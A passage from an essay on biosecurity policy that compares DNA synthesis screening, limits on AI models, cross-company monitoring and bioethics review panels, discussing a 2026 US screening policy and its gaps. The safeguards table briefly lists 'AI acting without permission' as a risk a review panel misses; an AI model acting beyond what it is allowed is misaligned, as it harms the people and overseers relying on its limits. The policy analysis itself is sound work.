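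The measures suit different attackers. A lone person with little money may give up if they can't get DNA or advice, but a state can make its own, so it has to be deterred by the risk of getting caught. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* adds that someone who questions several AI models and orders from several suppliers may look harmless to each company, so the companies need a way to share what they see. An ethicist on a review panel would not see those questions or orders.

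Checks on buyers became much stricter on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued the screening policy that suppliers to federally funded scientists must follow. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. New machines for making DNA must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

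Besides leaving out private buyers, the policy has other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes three specialists. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to run it. Kevin Esvelt thought attackers might get around the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall noted that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

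Inspectors can measure screening by placing a test order and seeing whether the supplier sends it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent spotting dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Nobody has set a comparable target for ethics advice.

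| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist on a review panel | Risky projects that scientists submit | Secret programmes, lone attackers, AI acting without permission | Compare decisions with and without the ethicist |
| DNA screening | Dangerous orders from screened suppliers | Unscreened suppliers, states that make their own DNA | Place test orders |
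| Limits on AI models | Dangerous requests to a controlled model | Downloaded models without safeguards | Try to get dangerous help |
| Monitoring and shared warnings | Suspicious patterns across companies | People who use private copies of a model | Simulate an attacker |
| Early warning, tracing and response | Spread after a release, and attackers who fear getting caught | The first infections, and attackers who don't care | Run outbreak exercises |

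Screening may also spread abroad more easily than ethics advice. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States made screening a condition of selling to Americans, foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep their American customers. An ethics panel that refuses an American project gives foreign laboratories no such reason to refuse it.

Ethicists could still help with these measures. Someone has to decide which scientists may use an AI model with fewer restrictions, and consider whether small laboratories in poor countries will find it harder to prove they are legitimate. Monitoring AI users also raises the surveillance worry that Holm described. An ethicist who helped write good rules for a screening system would affect every order it checked, while one on a review panel affects a few projects a year.

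### Indirect effects

Ethicists might do more good by influencing scientists than by voting on panels. If a virologist drops a reckless idea before writing it up, no panel has a record of it, so the formula above leaves out that benefit. Norms can affect even secret programmes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet laboratory working on biological weapons, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed much of what the programme was doing. Nobody knows whether teaching ethics makes scientists more likely to expose such work.

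Ethicists may also make the screening policy more legitimate to the public by consulting people and explaining who bears the costs. A future administration can rewrite the policy, but it might find a rule harder to abandon if the public understands it and thinks it fair. However, ethicists' approval can make dangerous work look respectable. In the invented example, if this led funders to support 1 per cent more equally dangerous research, it would add 1,000 expected deaths, more than the 750 that the ethicist prevented.

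Involving bioethicists in biosecurity also takes time from other problems. A bioethicist who moves into the field may be leaving work on dirty water or on patients who can't afford treatment, and officials who attend more meetings have less time to inspect laboratories. The money involved is small. In 2017 the office that supports the international ban on biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. A rich country could easily pay for more treaty staff, more test orders and several ethicists, but it would have trouble finding ethicists who already know enough about biosecurity.
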